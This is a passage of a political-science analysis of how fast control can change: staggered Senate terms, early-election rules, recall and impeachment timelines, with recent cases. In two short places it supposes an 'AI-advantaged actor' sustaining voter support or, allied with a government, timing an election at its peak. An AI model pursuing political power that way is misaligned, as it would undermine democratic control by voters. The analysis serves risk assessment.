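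Most of this supports long terms rather than staggered classes. But with long terms alone, a single landslide could still replace the entire Senate in one day, and staggering prevents that. Madison also cited regular turnover to answer critics who feared that the Senate would become a tyranny. He argued that new members would keep renewing it unless it had first corrupted the state legislatures that chose them.

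The Seventeenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, let voters elect senators directly instead of leaving the choice to state legislatures. Anyone who can persuade voters can now influence that choice, so staggering matters more.

The democratic objection to a staggered chamber is that it lets the voters of earlier years overrule those of today. After November 2028, about two-thirds of US senators will still hold seats won in 2024 and 2026. If the public has changed its mind for good reasons, such as a failed war or a corruption scandal, those senators delay the remedy just as they would delay a mistake. A leading opponent of the Constitution, writing as Brutus in 1788, raised a related concern that six years away from home would loosen a senator's ties to constituents. He wanted rules to force turnover.

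Madison replied that the public's considered view should win in the end, and that the Senate only delays it. This is a reasonable defence of a two-year delay, but four years is harder to defend, especially in a chamber that can veto everything the elected government tries to do. The argument also depends on people calming down. If an actor with an AI advantage could keep voters on its side through two or three elections, staggering would delay it without changing the outcome.

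### How staggered terms affect legislators

Madison's argument also depends on how members behave between their own elections. In theory, members who do not face voters soon should take a longer view and restrain colleagues who are campaigning. Research on staggered chambers gives this idea little support.

Willumsen, Stecker and Goetz (2018), in *The electoral connection in staggered parliaments*, counted the bills and amendments that members introduced in the upper houses of Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Activity rose as an election approached, more clearly for bills than for amendments, and members up for re-election behaved no differently from the rest. Willumsen, Stecker and Goetz tentatively attribute this to the strength of political parties, since a party wants to do well whichever of its members are on the ballot.

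Willumsen and Goetz (2019), in *How does staggered membership renewal affect parliamentary behaviour?*, found that, contrary to expectation, French senators became less active in parliament as their own election approached, while those in the other class became more active. They attribute this to France's use of an electoral college, made up mainly of local councillors' delegates, which gives senators different incentives from a popular election.

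The project that produced both papers reached a stronger conclusion in its final report, DFG's *Staggered membership renewal and differential time horizons in second chambers*. (DFG is Germany's main research funding body.) The report concludes that staggering had no effect at best, and at worst the opposite of the intended one. More frequent elections meant more periods of pre-election politics, and members who were not up for election joined in. These findings come from four countries where party discipline is generally stronger than in the United States, so American senators may behave differently.

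There is better evidence that long terms change how legislators work. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) uses two lotteries in Argentina. The country filled all 254 seats in its lower house in 1983, when democracy returned, and its whole Senate in 2001, after a constitutional reform. To restart staggered elections, Congress drew lots to decide which members would face re-election sooner.

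In the lower house, each party's delegation from each province was randomly split into two equal groups. A public draw on 20 January 1984 gave one group four-year terms and the other two-year terms. In December 2001, a draw by province gave senators terms of two, four or six years. Because the terms were assigned at random, any consistent difference in effort was probably due to term length rather than the kind of person who held the seat.

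The researchers tracked effort over roughly the first two years of these terms. They had six measures for the lower house, including attendance, speeches and bills passed, and three for the Senate. On a combined index, members with longer terms worked harder, by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate. In the lower house:

- Committee attendance was 50.8 per cent among members with two-year terms and 6.3 percentage points higher among those with four.
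- Floor attendance was 79.8 per cent among the two-year members and 2.5 points higher among the others.
- Members with four-year terms got almost twice as many of their own bills passed.

Time spent campaigning doesn't seem to explain the gap. Senators with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms, even though neither group was campaigning yet. In the lower house, the gap didn't widen in the second year, when members with two-year terms would have been seeking re-election. The effect was also stronger among members in competitive seats, who had the most reason to doubt they would still be in office to benefit from slow projects. J-PAL therefore concludes that longer terms encourage work that takes time to produce results.

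Attendance and bill counts measure the quantity of legislators' work but not its quality, and politicians have their own reasons to like long terms. Titiunik (2016) found that since 2000 legislators in at least 26 US states had considered proposals to lengthen their terms, none of which had passed.

These studies measure legislators' behaviour, not how quickly a party can take over a chamber. The delay in the Senate example comes from arithmetic, so it holds even if the remaining senators are lazy or short-sighted. But the research on staggering does weaken the hope that members who are not up for re-election at the next election will resist public pressure. If they follow their party, and their party accommodates a popular new movement, that movement could get laws through the chamber before it has a majority.

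### Removing a party after it has won

Staggering also protects the winner. Suppose a new party sweeps the US Senate contests of 2028 and 2030, and the public turns against it the day after the second election. It loses nothing in 2032, because it holds none of the Class 2 seats up for election that year. It loses its 34 Class 3 seats in 2034 and drops to 33 seats in January 2035. Its majority would have lasted four years, although it won no Senate contests after 2030. Voters could have taken the House and the presidency away from it two years earlier.

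The Democrats now have a weaker version of this protection. Of the nine seats they gained in 2026, eight are not up again until 2032. The ninth, in Ohio, came from a special election and is up in 2028. To win a majority in 2028, the Republicans must hold all 19 of their own seats being contested and take seven of the Democrats' 16, or six if they also win the vice-presidency. A Republican win in Minnesota in 2027 would reduce the number of seats they need to take by one.

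An assessor should therefore work out the earliest date on which a new party could win a majority in a staggered chamber, and the earliest date on which voters could take it away. In the American example, these dates are January 2031 and January 2035. The party needs overwhelming support on only two election days, two years apart, to hold the majority for those four years.

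## Who can call an early election, and how soon it is held

Staggered terms lengthen the minimum wait for a change of power, while an early election can cut it to weeks. In January 2026 Japan's prime minister dissolved the lower house with more than two and a half years of its term left, and the country voted 16 days later. An assessor of a parliamentary country therefore needs both the earliest and latest possible dates for the next election. The latest date is usually public, but the earliest depends on who can end the term and whether they want to.

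### What to look for in a constitution

The assessor should find out who can start a dissolution, who can block it, what must happen first, when the law forbids it, and how many days later the election must be held.

Prime ministers and cabinets are the most likely to be free to call an early election when they choose, mostly in older democracies with a monarch. Schleiter explains that parliaments in these countries took this power from the crown and passed it to the government without worrying much about limits. Newer democracies usually attach conditions to it. In a few countries, such as Austria, parliament can vote to dissolve itself, so a coalition party that changes sides can force an election the head of government doesn't want.

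An early election may need the agreement of a president or a parliament. Ireland's president can refuse to dissolve the lower house only if the prime minister has lost its support. A duty to consult someone is a much weaker limit, because the person consulted can't block the election.

Some constitutions allow dissolution only after a political failure, such as a lost confidence vote, a rejected budget or repeated failure to form a government. Others rule it out at certain times. Serbia's government, for example, may not propose dissolution while parliament is considering a motion to dismiss the government.

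| Country | Who starts it | Who can stop it | What must happen first | When the law rules it out | Time until the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | The monarch, in theory | Nothing | No set period | 25 working days |
| France | President | Nobody | The president consults the prime minister and the heads of both chambers | For a year after an early election | 20 to 40 days |
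| Germany | Chancellor | Parliament or the president | The chancellor loses a confidence vote | During a state of defence | At most 60 days |
| Japan | Cabinet | Nobody | Nothing | No set period | At most 40 days |
| Serbia | Government | President | The government gives reasons | In war or an emergency, or during a no-confidence motion | At most 60 days |

A short campaign also means an early deadline for candidates to register. In France's 2024 election, they had a week from the dissolution. In Japan in 2026 they had eight days from the prime minister's announcement, and in Britain in 2024 they had 16. An established party can find hundreds of candidates in that time, but a new party probably can't unless it started preparing before the election was called.

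### Scoring the power to dissolve

Goplerud and Schleiter, in *An Index of Assembly Dissolution Powers*, turn these rules into scores for 39 parliamentary democracies. Each prime minister, cabinet, parliament and president gets a score from 0, for no power to bring about an early election, to 10, for complete freedom to call one. The calculation starts at 10 and multiplies by a factor for each kind of constraint:

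score = 10 × role × trigger × collective × barriers × conditionality

A factor of 1 means no constraint. The others work like this:

- Role applies to whoever starts the process. It is 0.5 for a parliament that must first do something fairly ordinary, such as reject a budget, and 0.25 if only a crisis opens the way.
- Trigger applies to whoever takes the final decision. It is 0.5 for a president who can act only after someone else has started the process, or 0.25 if that also takes a crisis.
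- Collective reflects the difficulty of getting a group to agree. It is 0.85 for a cabinet, 0.7 for a simple majority in parliament and 0.4 for a two-thirds majority.
- Barriers falls by 0.1 for each year in which dissolution is unavailable.
- Conditionality halves the score for every other body that must consent, and takes off 5 per cent for every one that must be consulted.

Germany's chancellor can call a confidence vote without anyone's consent, but an early election also requires parliament to vote the government down and the president to agree to a dissolution. Each of these two requirements halves the chancellor's score, giving 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The German president scores 5, Japan's cabinet 8.5 and the French president 9.03. British prime ministers scored 10 until 2011, and everyone in Norway scores 0.

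Serbia is not in the index, but under its scoring rules the Serbian government would score 4.25 and the president 5, which suggests that neither could call an election without the other. In 2026, however, President Aleksandar Vučić dominated the party that ran the government, so he could in effect decide alone. The index measures only legal powers, although Goplerud and Schleiter suggest that researchers could add party ties to it.

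It also leaves out some rare rules, including limits on dissolving a parliament that came from an early election. France's score of 9.03 therefore does not reflect its one-year bar on dissolving parliament again. An assessor can use the scores to compare countries, but still has to check whether the power to dissolve parliament is currently available.

Goplerud and Schleiter tested whether the power to dissolve parliament helps the people who hold it, using 213 elections in 22 wealthy democracies. Where the prime minister or cabinet had wide freedom to use this power, the prime minister's party won about four to six percentage points more of the vote. The advantage was larger when the prime minister controlled the date alone than when the cabinet shared control.

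The economy also mattered less in those countries. Where prime ministers lacked the power to call early elections, an extra percentage point of growth relative to the international trend went with 1.3 points more of the vote, and an extra point of unemployment went with 0.7 points less. Where they had that power, the effect of growth was weaker and higher unemployment didn't reliably go with a lower share of the vote. This fits the idea that leaders avoid facing voters at bad moments.

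Because the comparison is between countries, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Several countries with powerful prime ministers, such as Britain and Canada, have electoral systems that favour large parties. The advantage remains after controlling for single-party and majority government, which partly addresses this concern.

### How often elections come early

According to Schleiter, 28 of 35 constitutions in post-war Europe let governments influence the timing of elections, and 42 per cent of elections in that period came early. The period runs from the end of the Second World War to no later than April 2018, when Schleiter presented the figures. In Britain, prime ministers called 10 of 17 post-war elections early to suit themselves.

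Early elections are therefore routine, but they raise a country's average exposure less than one might expect. Dividing six months by the average lengths of parliaments given earlier shows the chance of a polling day in that time, provided two elections never fall within the same six months:

| Type of term | Average time between elections | Chance of a polling day within six months |
|---|---|---|
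| Governments can freely call elections | 3.3 years | 15% |
| Semi-fixed | 3.8 years | 13% |
| Fixed, as in Norway | 4 years | 12.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ by less than three percentage points. The difference in predictability is larger. An assessor in Norway can rule out a national election for most of any four-year term, but an assessor in Denmark almost never can, because the prime minister may call an election at any time.

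The 42 per cent also combines elections that governments called months early while ahead in the polls with elections that followed the collapse of a coalition. Only the second kind gives an outsider a chance to win power at a time the government didn't choose.

### When leaders choose to dissolve

Strøm and Swindle's 2002 article *Strategic Parliamentary Dissolution* models the decision to call an early election as a trade-off. The leader might win a new term, but gives up the time left in the current one and pays the costs of a campaign. The leader must also consider whether anyone could refuse the dissolution or form another government instead. Goplerud and Schleiter consider the study a major advance but find its measures of dissolution powers coarse.

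A much simpler version of the trade-off counts only months in office. Suppose a full term lasts T months and r months remain. The leader has a chance p of winning now and a chance q of winning at the regular election. Let v be the value of a month in the present parliament compared with a month after a win, so that v is 1 for a secure majority and lower for a government that can barely pass a law. Calling the election now beats waiting until the end of the term if:

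p − q > vr/T

A government with a secure majority and one year left of a five-year term benefits from an early election only if its chance of winning is at least 20 percentage points higher now than it would be later. With three years left, the difference must be at least 60 points, or 30 if the government has so little control that v is only 0.5. Leaders should therefore call early elections mostly near the end of a term, or when their current parliament is of little use to them.

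The formula leaves out campaign costs and the option of dissolving parliament in between. It also assumes the leader can estimate p, but several recent leaders could not.

Governments seem to gain votes by calling elections at a favorable time. Schleiter and Tavits studied 27 European countries in 2016, and Schleiter reports their estimate that opportunistic timing adds as much as five percentage points to the vote of the prime minister's party. A gain of that size can decide a close race but cannot save a government that is far behind. Many governments never get a big enough lead to exploit, and Goplerud and Schleiter think this is why such elections are not more common.

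Leaders can also benefit from the power to call an early election without using it. A popular minority government can threaten an election to win concessions from parties that would lose seats. Bulmer points out that the threat also discourages members of parliament from dismissing a government, because they might lose their own seats in the resulting election.

### Serbia in 2026

Serbia shows how quickly an early election can follow once a leader agrees to one, and how long that agreement can take.

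On 1 November 2024 a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad, Serbia, killing 16 people. Students led protests that first demanded an investigation and later also an early election. President Aleksandar Vučić repeatedly promised one, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Serbia to go to polls on Oct 25 for snap elections*, but the next vote was not due until December 2027.

The formal steps took only days. Xinhua's *Serbian president dissolves parliament, calls snap elections for Oct. 25* (2026) reports that the government proposed dissolution on 7 September 2026, and that Vučić signed the decree on 9 September and set the vote for 25 October. The campaign lasted 46 days, and the election came about 14 months early, but 723 days after the disaster that started the protests.

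Vučić had a personal reason to hold the early election. The constitution did not allow him another presidential term, and ABC News' *Serbia's government proposes dissolving Parliament for early election* (2026) reported that he might become prime minister instead. His party had already nominated him for the post, and he resigned as president on 27 September to campaign.

Vučić's coalition lost the election, winning 103 of the 250 seats against 140 for the Student List, which grew out of the protests, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's new parliament formally constituted* (2026). With nearly all polling stations counted, the Government of Serbia's *Latest RIK data* gave the Student List 52.65 per cent of the vote and the coalition 39.22. That 13-point lead is far larger than a well-chosen election date is likely to overcome.

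Serbia's Student List had formally existed for only about a month when Meduza's *Can Serbia’s student protesters stop Aleksandar Vučić from becoming prime minister?* (2026) described the race, two days before the list won the national election. But almost two years of mass protest had already given it supporters and a nationwide reputation, so the campaign's length is a poor guide to how long such a victory takes.

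The winners still had not formed a government six weeks later. Parliament met on 17 November and has 90 days, until 15 February 2027, to elect one. If it fails, the constitution requires another dissolution. On 3 December, parliament's deputy speaker hoped for a government by the end of the year, according to European Western Balkans' *Serbia’s new government could be formed by the end of the year* (2026). If parliament meets that date, the wait from dissolution to a new government will be at most 113 days.

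### Germany, France and Japan

Germany's 2025 election followed a budget dispute. On 6 November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, and the coalition lost its majority. Scholz could not call an election himself, so he asked for a confidence vote, lost it on 16 December by 394 votes to 207, and asked the president to dissolve parliament. The president did so on 27 December, and Germans voted on 23 February 2025, seven months before the scheduled date.

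The 58 days from dissolution to polling day therefore understate how long the process took. The vote came 109 days after the coalition collapsed, and Friedrich Merz became chancellor another 72 days later. Even with an early election, the change of leader took almost exactly six months.

The French president can force an early election much faster. On the evening of 9 June 2024, after his alliance lost heavily in the European elections, Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly three years before its term was due to end. The first round took place 21 days later and the second a week after that. Macron's alliance fell from about 250 of the 577 seats to fewer than 170, and no group came near a majority.

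The constitution then barred another dissolution for a year. When the Assembly dismissed Michel Barnier's government on 4 December 2024, Macron had to find another prime minister from the same divided parliament. An early election in France can therefore delay the next one, because a party or alliance that narrowly misses a majority can't get a second vote soon afterwards. The end of the bar doesn't guarantee an election either. Another government fell in September 2025, after the bar had expired, and Macron again appointed a new prime minister instead of dissolving the Assembly.

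Japan's 2026 election is the clearest recent example of successful timing. Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and had high approval ratings, but the governing coalition had only a bare majority in the lower house and none in the upper. Takaichi dissolved the lower house on 23 January 2026. In the election 16 days later, on 8 February, the Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of the 465 seats, up from 191 in 2024. This was more than the two-thirds majority needed to override the upper house, so the government could pass laws even if the upper house rejected them.

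Under the simple formula, a leader with a secure majority and 32 months left in a 48-month term should call an early election only if the chance of winning is 67 percentage points higher now than later. Takaichi's majority wasn't secure, and a larger one was worth much more than a few extra months in office.

### Britain's fixed-term law

Britain tried to take the power to call early elections away from its prime ministers. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 set elections five years apart and allowed an early one in only two circumstances. Two-thirds of all members of parliament, or 434, could vote for it, or a simple majority could pass a motion of no confidence in the government. The second route led to an election unless a government won parliament's confidence within 14 days.

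The two-thirds rule gave the opposition a veto, but opposition parties found it awkward to refuse a chance to replace the government. In April 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election when she was about 20 points ahead in the polls. The Labour Party voted for it, even though it was expected to lose. May lost her majority in the June election.

In 2019 Boris Johnson asked Parliament three times for an early election under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which required a two-thirds majority. He failed each time because the opposition refused to support him. Parliament then passed a short law, which needed only a simple majority, setting an election for 12 December. The Act could not prevent this, because the British Parliament can change any law by an ordinary vote.

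The index gives Parliament a score of 4 under the 2011 Act, after applying its 0.4 factor for a two-thirds majority. That score was accurate for the Act's own procedure but overstated how hard it was to call an early election. Goplerud and Schleiter note that Britain, New Zealand and Israel lack the entrenched constitutions that make such rules hard to change elsewhere. An assessor should check how many votes are needed to amend a dissolution rule as well as to satisfy it.

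Critics blamed the Act for the paralysis of 2019, when a government without a majority could neither pass its main policy nor call an election. Parliament repealed it in March 2022 and let the prime minister choose the date again. If nobody dissolves the current Parliament sooner, its term ends on 9 July 2029, five years after it first met. The election must then take place by 15 August 2029, which is 983 days after 6 December 2026.

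An election could come much sooner than that date. If the prime minister dissolved Parliament on 7 December 2026, the country would vote in the third week of January, since holidays don't count towards the 25 working days. The wait is therefore between six weeks and 32 months, and the prime minister alone can choose almost any date in between.

### When incumbents call elections they may lose

Someone outside government usually can't trigger an early election, and gaining public support may make one harder to bring about. A prime minister who sees a challenger rising in the polls has a reason to wait. So do governing-party members who would lose their seats, and the opposition often needs some of them to win a no-confidence vote. Public support therefore shortens the wait only if something else forces an election.

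Yet leaders do call elections and lose them. Here are the four cases above, with Britain's 2024 election added:

| Election | Dissolution | Vote | Days between | How early | Result for the leader's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 9 June | 30 June and 7 July | 21 and 28 | 3 years | Lost about a third of its seats |
| Britain, 2024 | 30 May | 4 July | 35 | 7 months | Lost power |
| Germany, 2025 | 27 December 2024 | 23 February | 58 | 7 months | Lost the chancellorship |
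| Japan, 2026 | 23 January | 8 February | 16 | 2 years 8 months | Won two-thirds of the seats |
| Serbia, 2026 | 9 September | 25 October | 46 | 14 months | Lost its majority |

Only one of the five leaders gained from the early vote. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they aren't a reliable guide to how often early elections backfire. But they show that an assessor shouldn't rule out an early election just because the government is behind in the polls.

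Each of the leaders who lost had a reason not to wait. Scholz had no majority and couldn't pass a budget. Rishi Sunak was about 20 points behind in the polls when he called Britain's election, but he had to hold one within months anyway. Macron already lacked a majority, and Vučić faced a term limit and continuing protests. Vučić and Macron may also have overestimated their chances.

Some rules remove the leader's choice. Israel's parliament dissolves automatically if it misses the deadline for passing a budget. It dissolved this way on 23 December 2020, which led to an election 90 days later. That election led in June 2021 to a government without Benjamin Netanyahu, who had been prime minister for 12 years. Coalition partners with a grievance can use such a deadline to force an election the prime minister doesn't want.

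An AI-advantaged actor allied with the government is in a much stronger position than one opposing it. It could build support before its rivals know an election is coming, then have the government call one when that support peaks. In Japan or France, opponents would have only a few weeks to respond. Tighter dissolution rules reduce that advantage, but Schleiter finds that they don't make governments last longer. Parties settle more crises inside the sitting parliament, sometimes by replacing the government without an election.

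An assessor can judge whether a government may soon be forced into an election by counting how many members would have to defect to end its majority, and by noting the dates of the next budget and any scheduled confidence vote. A government with a majority of two and a budget due in March may be more likely to be forced into one than a government with a majority of 100 that is 20 points behind in the polls.

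## Removing an officeholder by recall or impeachment

Recall and impeachment remove one person, often someone whose term is otherwise fixed, whereas an early election ends the term of a whole parliament. Voters decide a recall, while legislators or judges decide an impeachment. Voters don't always get to choose the replacement, so an assessor needs both the earliest date the incumbent could go and the earliest date a newly elected successor could take over.

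### The steps of a recall

Most recall laws follow roughly the same order:

1. A protected period stops the losing side from trying to undo an election straight away. Nobody can start a recall against a Taiwanese legislator in the first year after taking office, according to Global Taiwan Institute (2025). California protects local officials for 90 days but gives state officials no such period.
2. Supporters draw up a petition naming the official. In California they must give a reason, but any reason will do, because nobody may review whether it is sufficient (Justia's *California Constitution* has the text).
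3. They collect signatures from a set share of voters within a time limit.
4. Officials check that the signatures are valid.
5. Voters decide whether to remove the official. Some laws also require a minimum turnout or a minimum number of votes for removal.
6. Someone fills the post. Voters may choose a successor on the same ballot or at a later election, or a deputy may take over.

Minimum-vote rules can keep an unpopular incumbent in office. On 13 July 2025, 67 per cent of those voting wanted to remove a councillor in Nantou, Taiwan, but *2025 Taiwanese recall votes* records that their 12,160 votes fell short of the 14,302 required. The councillor kept the seat without campaigning. Supporters of a recall therefore have to win a majority and also get enough people to the polls for an unscheduled vote.

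### California's rules in days

The California Secretary of State's *Procedures for Recalling State and Local Officials* (2024) sets out the steps for recalling a governor. The petition needs signatures equal to 12 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, including a minimum number from each of five counties. The times in this table run from the day supporters file their notice, with five business days counted as a week and holidays ignored.

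| Step | Time allowed | Day reached if everyone uses all of it |
|---|---|---|
| The governor replies to the notice | 7 days | 7 |
| Supporters submit a blank petition | 10 days | 17 |
| The secretary of state checks its wording | 10 days | 27 |
| Supporters collect signatures | 160 days | 187 |
| Counties check the signatures | 60 business days | 271 |
| The secretary of state tells counties there are enough | 10 days | 281 |
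| People who signed may change their minds | 30 business days | 323 |
| Officials subtract the withdrawals | 12 business days | 339 |
| The finance department estimates the cost | 30 business days | 381 |
| A legislative committee reviews the estimate | 30 days | 411 |
| Voters decide | 60 to 80 days after certification | 491 |

Officials can hold the vote as late as 180 days after certification if they combine it with a scheduled election. The legislature can speed up the process by providing the money in advance, which lets it skip the cost review.

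A recall takes at least 109 days because it includes 7 days for the governor's reply, 42 for signature withdrawals and 60 before the vote. These periods would remain even if supporters gathered every signature in a day and officials checked them instantly. Better persuasion can shorten only the 160 days for collecting signatures.

### The recalls of 2003 and 2021

California has voted twice on whether to recall a governor. Voters replaced Gray Davis with Arnold Schwarzenegger in 2003 and kept Gavin Newsom in 2021.

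| | Davis | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approve the petition | 25 March 2003 | 10 June 2020 |
| Valid signatures needed | 897,158 | 1,495,709 |
| Valid signatures collected | 1,356,408 | 1,719,900 |
| Recall qualifies for the ballot | 23 July 2003 (day 120) | 1 July 2021 (day 386) |
| Vote | 7 October 2003 (day 196) | 14 September 2021 (day 461) |
| Votes for removal | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| Successor takes office | 17 November 2003 (day 237) | None |

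An anti-tax group started the campaign against Governor Davis, blaming him for a budget deficit of more than $30 billion. The campaign sped up in May, when Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, paid for a professional operation that said it had collected about 70 per cent of the valid signatures, according to ACE Project.

The actor Arnold Schwarzenegger entered California's 2003 recall election on 6 August, three days before nominations closed, and became governor 103 days later. Candidates needed 65 signatures and a fee of $3,500 to enter, and 135 qualified. For a famous newcomer, a recall that other people have already organised can be one of the fastest routes to a powerful office.

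The Newsom petition would have failed under the normal deadline. By the end of October 2020 its supporters had only about 56,000 valid signatures, with less than three weeks left. On 6 November a judge gave them four more months because of the pandemic. The same day, Newsom attended a restaurant party that broke the spirit of the state's Covid guidance, and supporters then collected hundreds of thousands of signatures. Only 43 people removed their names during the later withdrawal period, which did not exist in 2003, but that period and the other steps between the count and certification took 66 days.

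Attempts to recall California state officials rarely reach a vote. Before the 2003 recall of Governor Gray Davis, Californians had tried to recall governors 31 times, and none of those attempts reached the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State. By 2021, they had started 179 recalls across all state offices, of which 11 reached a vote. Six succeeded, removing Davis and five legislators.

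### Recalls that only create a vacancy

Until now, Californians have decided on a single ballot whether to remove an official and who should take over. The official could not run as a replacement, and the winning replacement needed only more votes than any other candidate. In 2021 the leading replacement candidate, Larry Elder, got 3.6 million votes, while 7.9 million people voted to keep Newsom. If a narrow majority had voted to remove Newsom, Elder would have become governor with far fewer votes than were cast to keep Newsom.

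In November 2026 California voters approved Proposition 5, which removes the second question. About 52 per cent were in favour with 91 per cent of the vote counted (Wolffe, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*, 2026). The change takes effect five days after the secretary of state files the official result. Certification is due by 11 December (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026), so the old rule should end by 16 December.

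The lieutenant governor will now replace a recalled governor. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 5* (2026), voters choose a new governor only if the removal comes before nominations close for the next statewide election in the first two years of the term. The special election, in which the recalled governor may run, then takes place alongside the statewide primary. If nobody wins a majority, the top two candidates advance to the November general election, according to GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*.

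For the governor who takes office on 4 January 2027, nominations for the relevant primary, on 7 March 2028, should close on 10 December 2027. Opponents who start on inauguration day therefore have 340 days to complete a recall if they want voters to pick the successor. The 2003 campaign would have met that limit even with the withdrawal period added, but the 2021 campaign would have missed it, as would any campaign in which officials used all the time the law allows. If the governor were removed after the deadline, the lieutenant governor would serve until January 2031.

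Proposition 5 makes a newcomer's wait, which could otherwise be a few months, at least 15 months from 6 December 2026. It has much less effect on the wait of an actor who already has the lieutenant governor's support.

### Taiwan's mass recalls of 2025

Recall can also change control of a legislature if enough members face it at the same time. In Taiwan's 2024 elections, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidency but took 51 of the 113 seats in parliament. The Kuomintang (KMT) won 52, and with a smaller party and two independents it controlled 62. When this majority tried to expand parliament's powers over the executive, large protests followed, and civic groups set out to recall KMT members.

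Recall petitions against Taiwan's legislators could start only in February 2025, a year after the legislators took office. They could target only district representatives, because the law exempts members elected from party lists. That same month, tighter petition rules that the KMT and its ally had passed in December 2024 took effect. They required every signer to supply a photocopy of an identity card, according to Taipei Times (2025).

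A successful recall would have led to a by-election within three months, in which the removed legislator could not stand, according to International IDEA (2025). Twelve removals would have left the opposition with 50 seats against the DPP's 51, giving the DPP a majority until the by-elections. The DPP would have needed to win at least six of those by-elections to keep its majority.

Focus Taiwan's *LIVE UPDATE/Results of 2025 Taiwan recall vote* (2025) reported that all 24 KMT legislators facing recall on 26 July survived. Removing a legislator required more votes for than against, and the votes in favour had to equal at least a quarter of the district's eligible voters. Seven of the recalls reached the quarter threshold but did not win a majority. Seven more legislators survived recall votes on 23 August, so all 31 recalls failed.

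All 24 July recalls were in districts that leaned towards the KMT. National polls in the three months before the vote put support for the recalls at about 40 per cent and opposition at 44 to 49 per cent. Global Taiwan Institute's *Results of the July 26 Recall Elections* (2025) suggests that many people saw the recalls as a partisan tool and did not want to reverse the 2024 result. The campaign shows that a well-organised movement can force dozens of recall votes within six months of the first lawful day, although collecting enough signatures was much easier than changing how a district votes.

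### Why recalls of presidents are rare

No national president has ever lost office through a recall vote. Few constitutions allow one, though Bolivia, Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela do.

Venezuela held the best-known recall vote on 15 August 2004. Its constitution lets voters seek a recall once half the president's term has passed, if 20 per cent of the electorate sign a petition. Opponents of Hugo Chávez collected signatures over four days from 28 November 2003, but the electoral authority disputed hundreds of thousands of them and made people confirm theirs the following May. The vote took place 261 days after signing began. About 4 million people voted to remove Chávez, more than the 3.8 million who had elected him in 2000, but 5.8 million voted to keep him.

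If Chávez had lost the recall vote on 15 August, Venezuelans would have elected a new president within 30 days. If he had lost after 19 August, the vice-president would have served out the term, so the delay nearly ruled out a new election. In 2016 the authorities stopped a recall against Nicolás Maduro before it reached a vote.

Evo Morales of Bolivia in 2008 and Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico in 2022 also faced recall votes, and both won easily. López Obrador's own supporters had promoted the Mexican vote, and turnout was about 18 per cent, less than half the level required for a binding result.

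Some constitutional theorists have suggested that recall could serve the same purpose in a presidential system as a vote of no confidence in a parliamentary one. The main objection is that a government chosen by a majority needs to stay in office long enough to govern, even though majorities come and go. In a parliamentary system, the members who installed a prime minister can act together to replace a leader they have lost faith in while keeping their own majority in power.

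The voters who elected a president have no such way to coordinate. Anyone who starts a recall needs help from those who lost the last election, who want to win power as well as discipline the president. Every recall is therefore partly a rerun of that election, which threatens the whole government. On this view, constitution-writers have good reason to avoid presidential recall or restrict it heavily.

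The California and Taiwan cases fit this account, since the defeated side supplied much of the support in each. But there are simpler explanations for the rarity. For example, presidents often influence the writing of constitutions. The objection is also weaker when a deputy from the same party takes over, because the losing side then gains less from a recall.

### Impeachment and South Korea's 183 days

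In an impeachment, legislators accuse an officeholder, and either they or a court decide on removal. Unlike a vote of no confidence, impeachment normally takes more than a simple majority. The grounds can be criminal or political, so the number of votes required is often a better guide to how hard removal is than the list of offences. Ghana's constitution, for instance, allows removal for reasons that include disagreement over policy.

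South Korea went from a constitutional crisis to a newly elected president in six months. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted within hours to end it. Impeachment needed 200 of the Assembly's 300 votes, and the opposition parties had 192. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed when nearly all of Yoon's party boycotted the vote. A second attempt a week later passed with 204 votes, so at least 12 members of Yoon's party must have supported it.

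| Date | Event | Days since martial law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law | 0 |
| 14 December 2024 | The Assembly impeaches Yoon, who is suspended | 11 |
| 4 April 2025 | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon | 122 |
| 11 May 2025 | Candidate registration closes | 159 |
| 3 June 2025 | Voters elect Lee Jae-myung | 182 |
| 4 June 2025 | Lee takes office | 183 |

The court had 180 days to decide and took 111. The constitution then required an election within 60 days, and the winner had almost no handover period. Lee began a full five-year term 23 months before Yoon's would have ended.

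South Korea's previous presidential removal, in 2016–17, took about as long. President Park Geun-hye's successor took office 152 days after the impeachment vote, compared with 172 in Yoon's case. The court can also reinstate an impeached president, as it did with Roh Moo-hyun in 2004 after 63 days. Lee led the largest opposition party and had narrowly lost the previous presidential election, so his case is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do with 37 days to register.

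In many presidential systems, impeachment does not trigger an early election. If the US Senate convicted a president, the vice-president would serve out the term, which ends in the January after a scheduled presidential election. Brazil's Senate removed President Dilma Rousseff on 31 August 2016, and Vice-President Michel Temer, who belonged to a different party, governed for the remaining 28 months of her term without a new election.

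| Removal | Who takes over at first | When voters' choice takes office |
|---|---|---|
| California governor, old recall rules | The winner on the same ballot | Once the result is official |
| California governor, Proposition 5 | Lieutenant governor | After the next statewide primary or general election, or at the end of the term |
| Taiwanese district legislator, recall | Nobody | After a by-election within three months |
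| South Korean president, impeachment | An acting president | After an election within 60 days |
| US president, impeachment | Vice-president | After the next scheduled election |

### Are fixed terms too rigid?

The political scientist Juan Linz argued in a 1985 essay that presidential systems are less likely than parliamentary ones to remain stable democracies. One reason he gave was the fixed term. A parliament can replace a failing prime minister, but a president who has lost all support stays until the term ends, and opponents may conclude that only a coup will bring change.

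Mainwaring and Shugart (1997), in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, accept that the rigidity of fixed presidential terms can be a serious liability. They propose a shorter term, preferably four years, so that an unpopular president leaves sooner. But they point out that flexibility has drawbacks too. Democracy failed in Somalia and Thailand partly because parliaments could not keep a viable government in office. A higher threshold for removing the executive can make policy more predictable.

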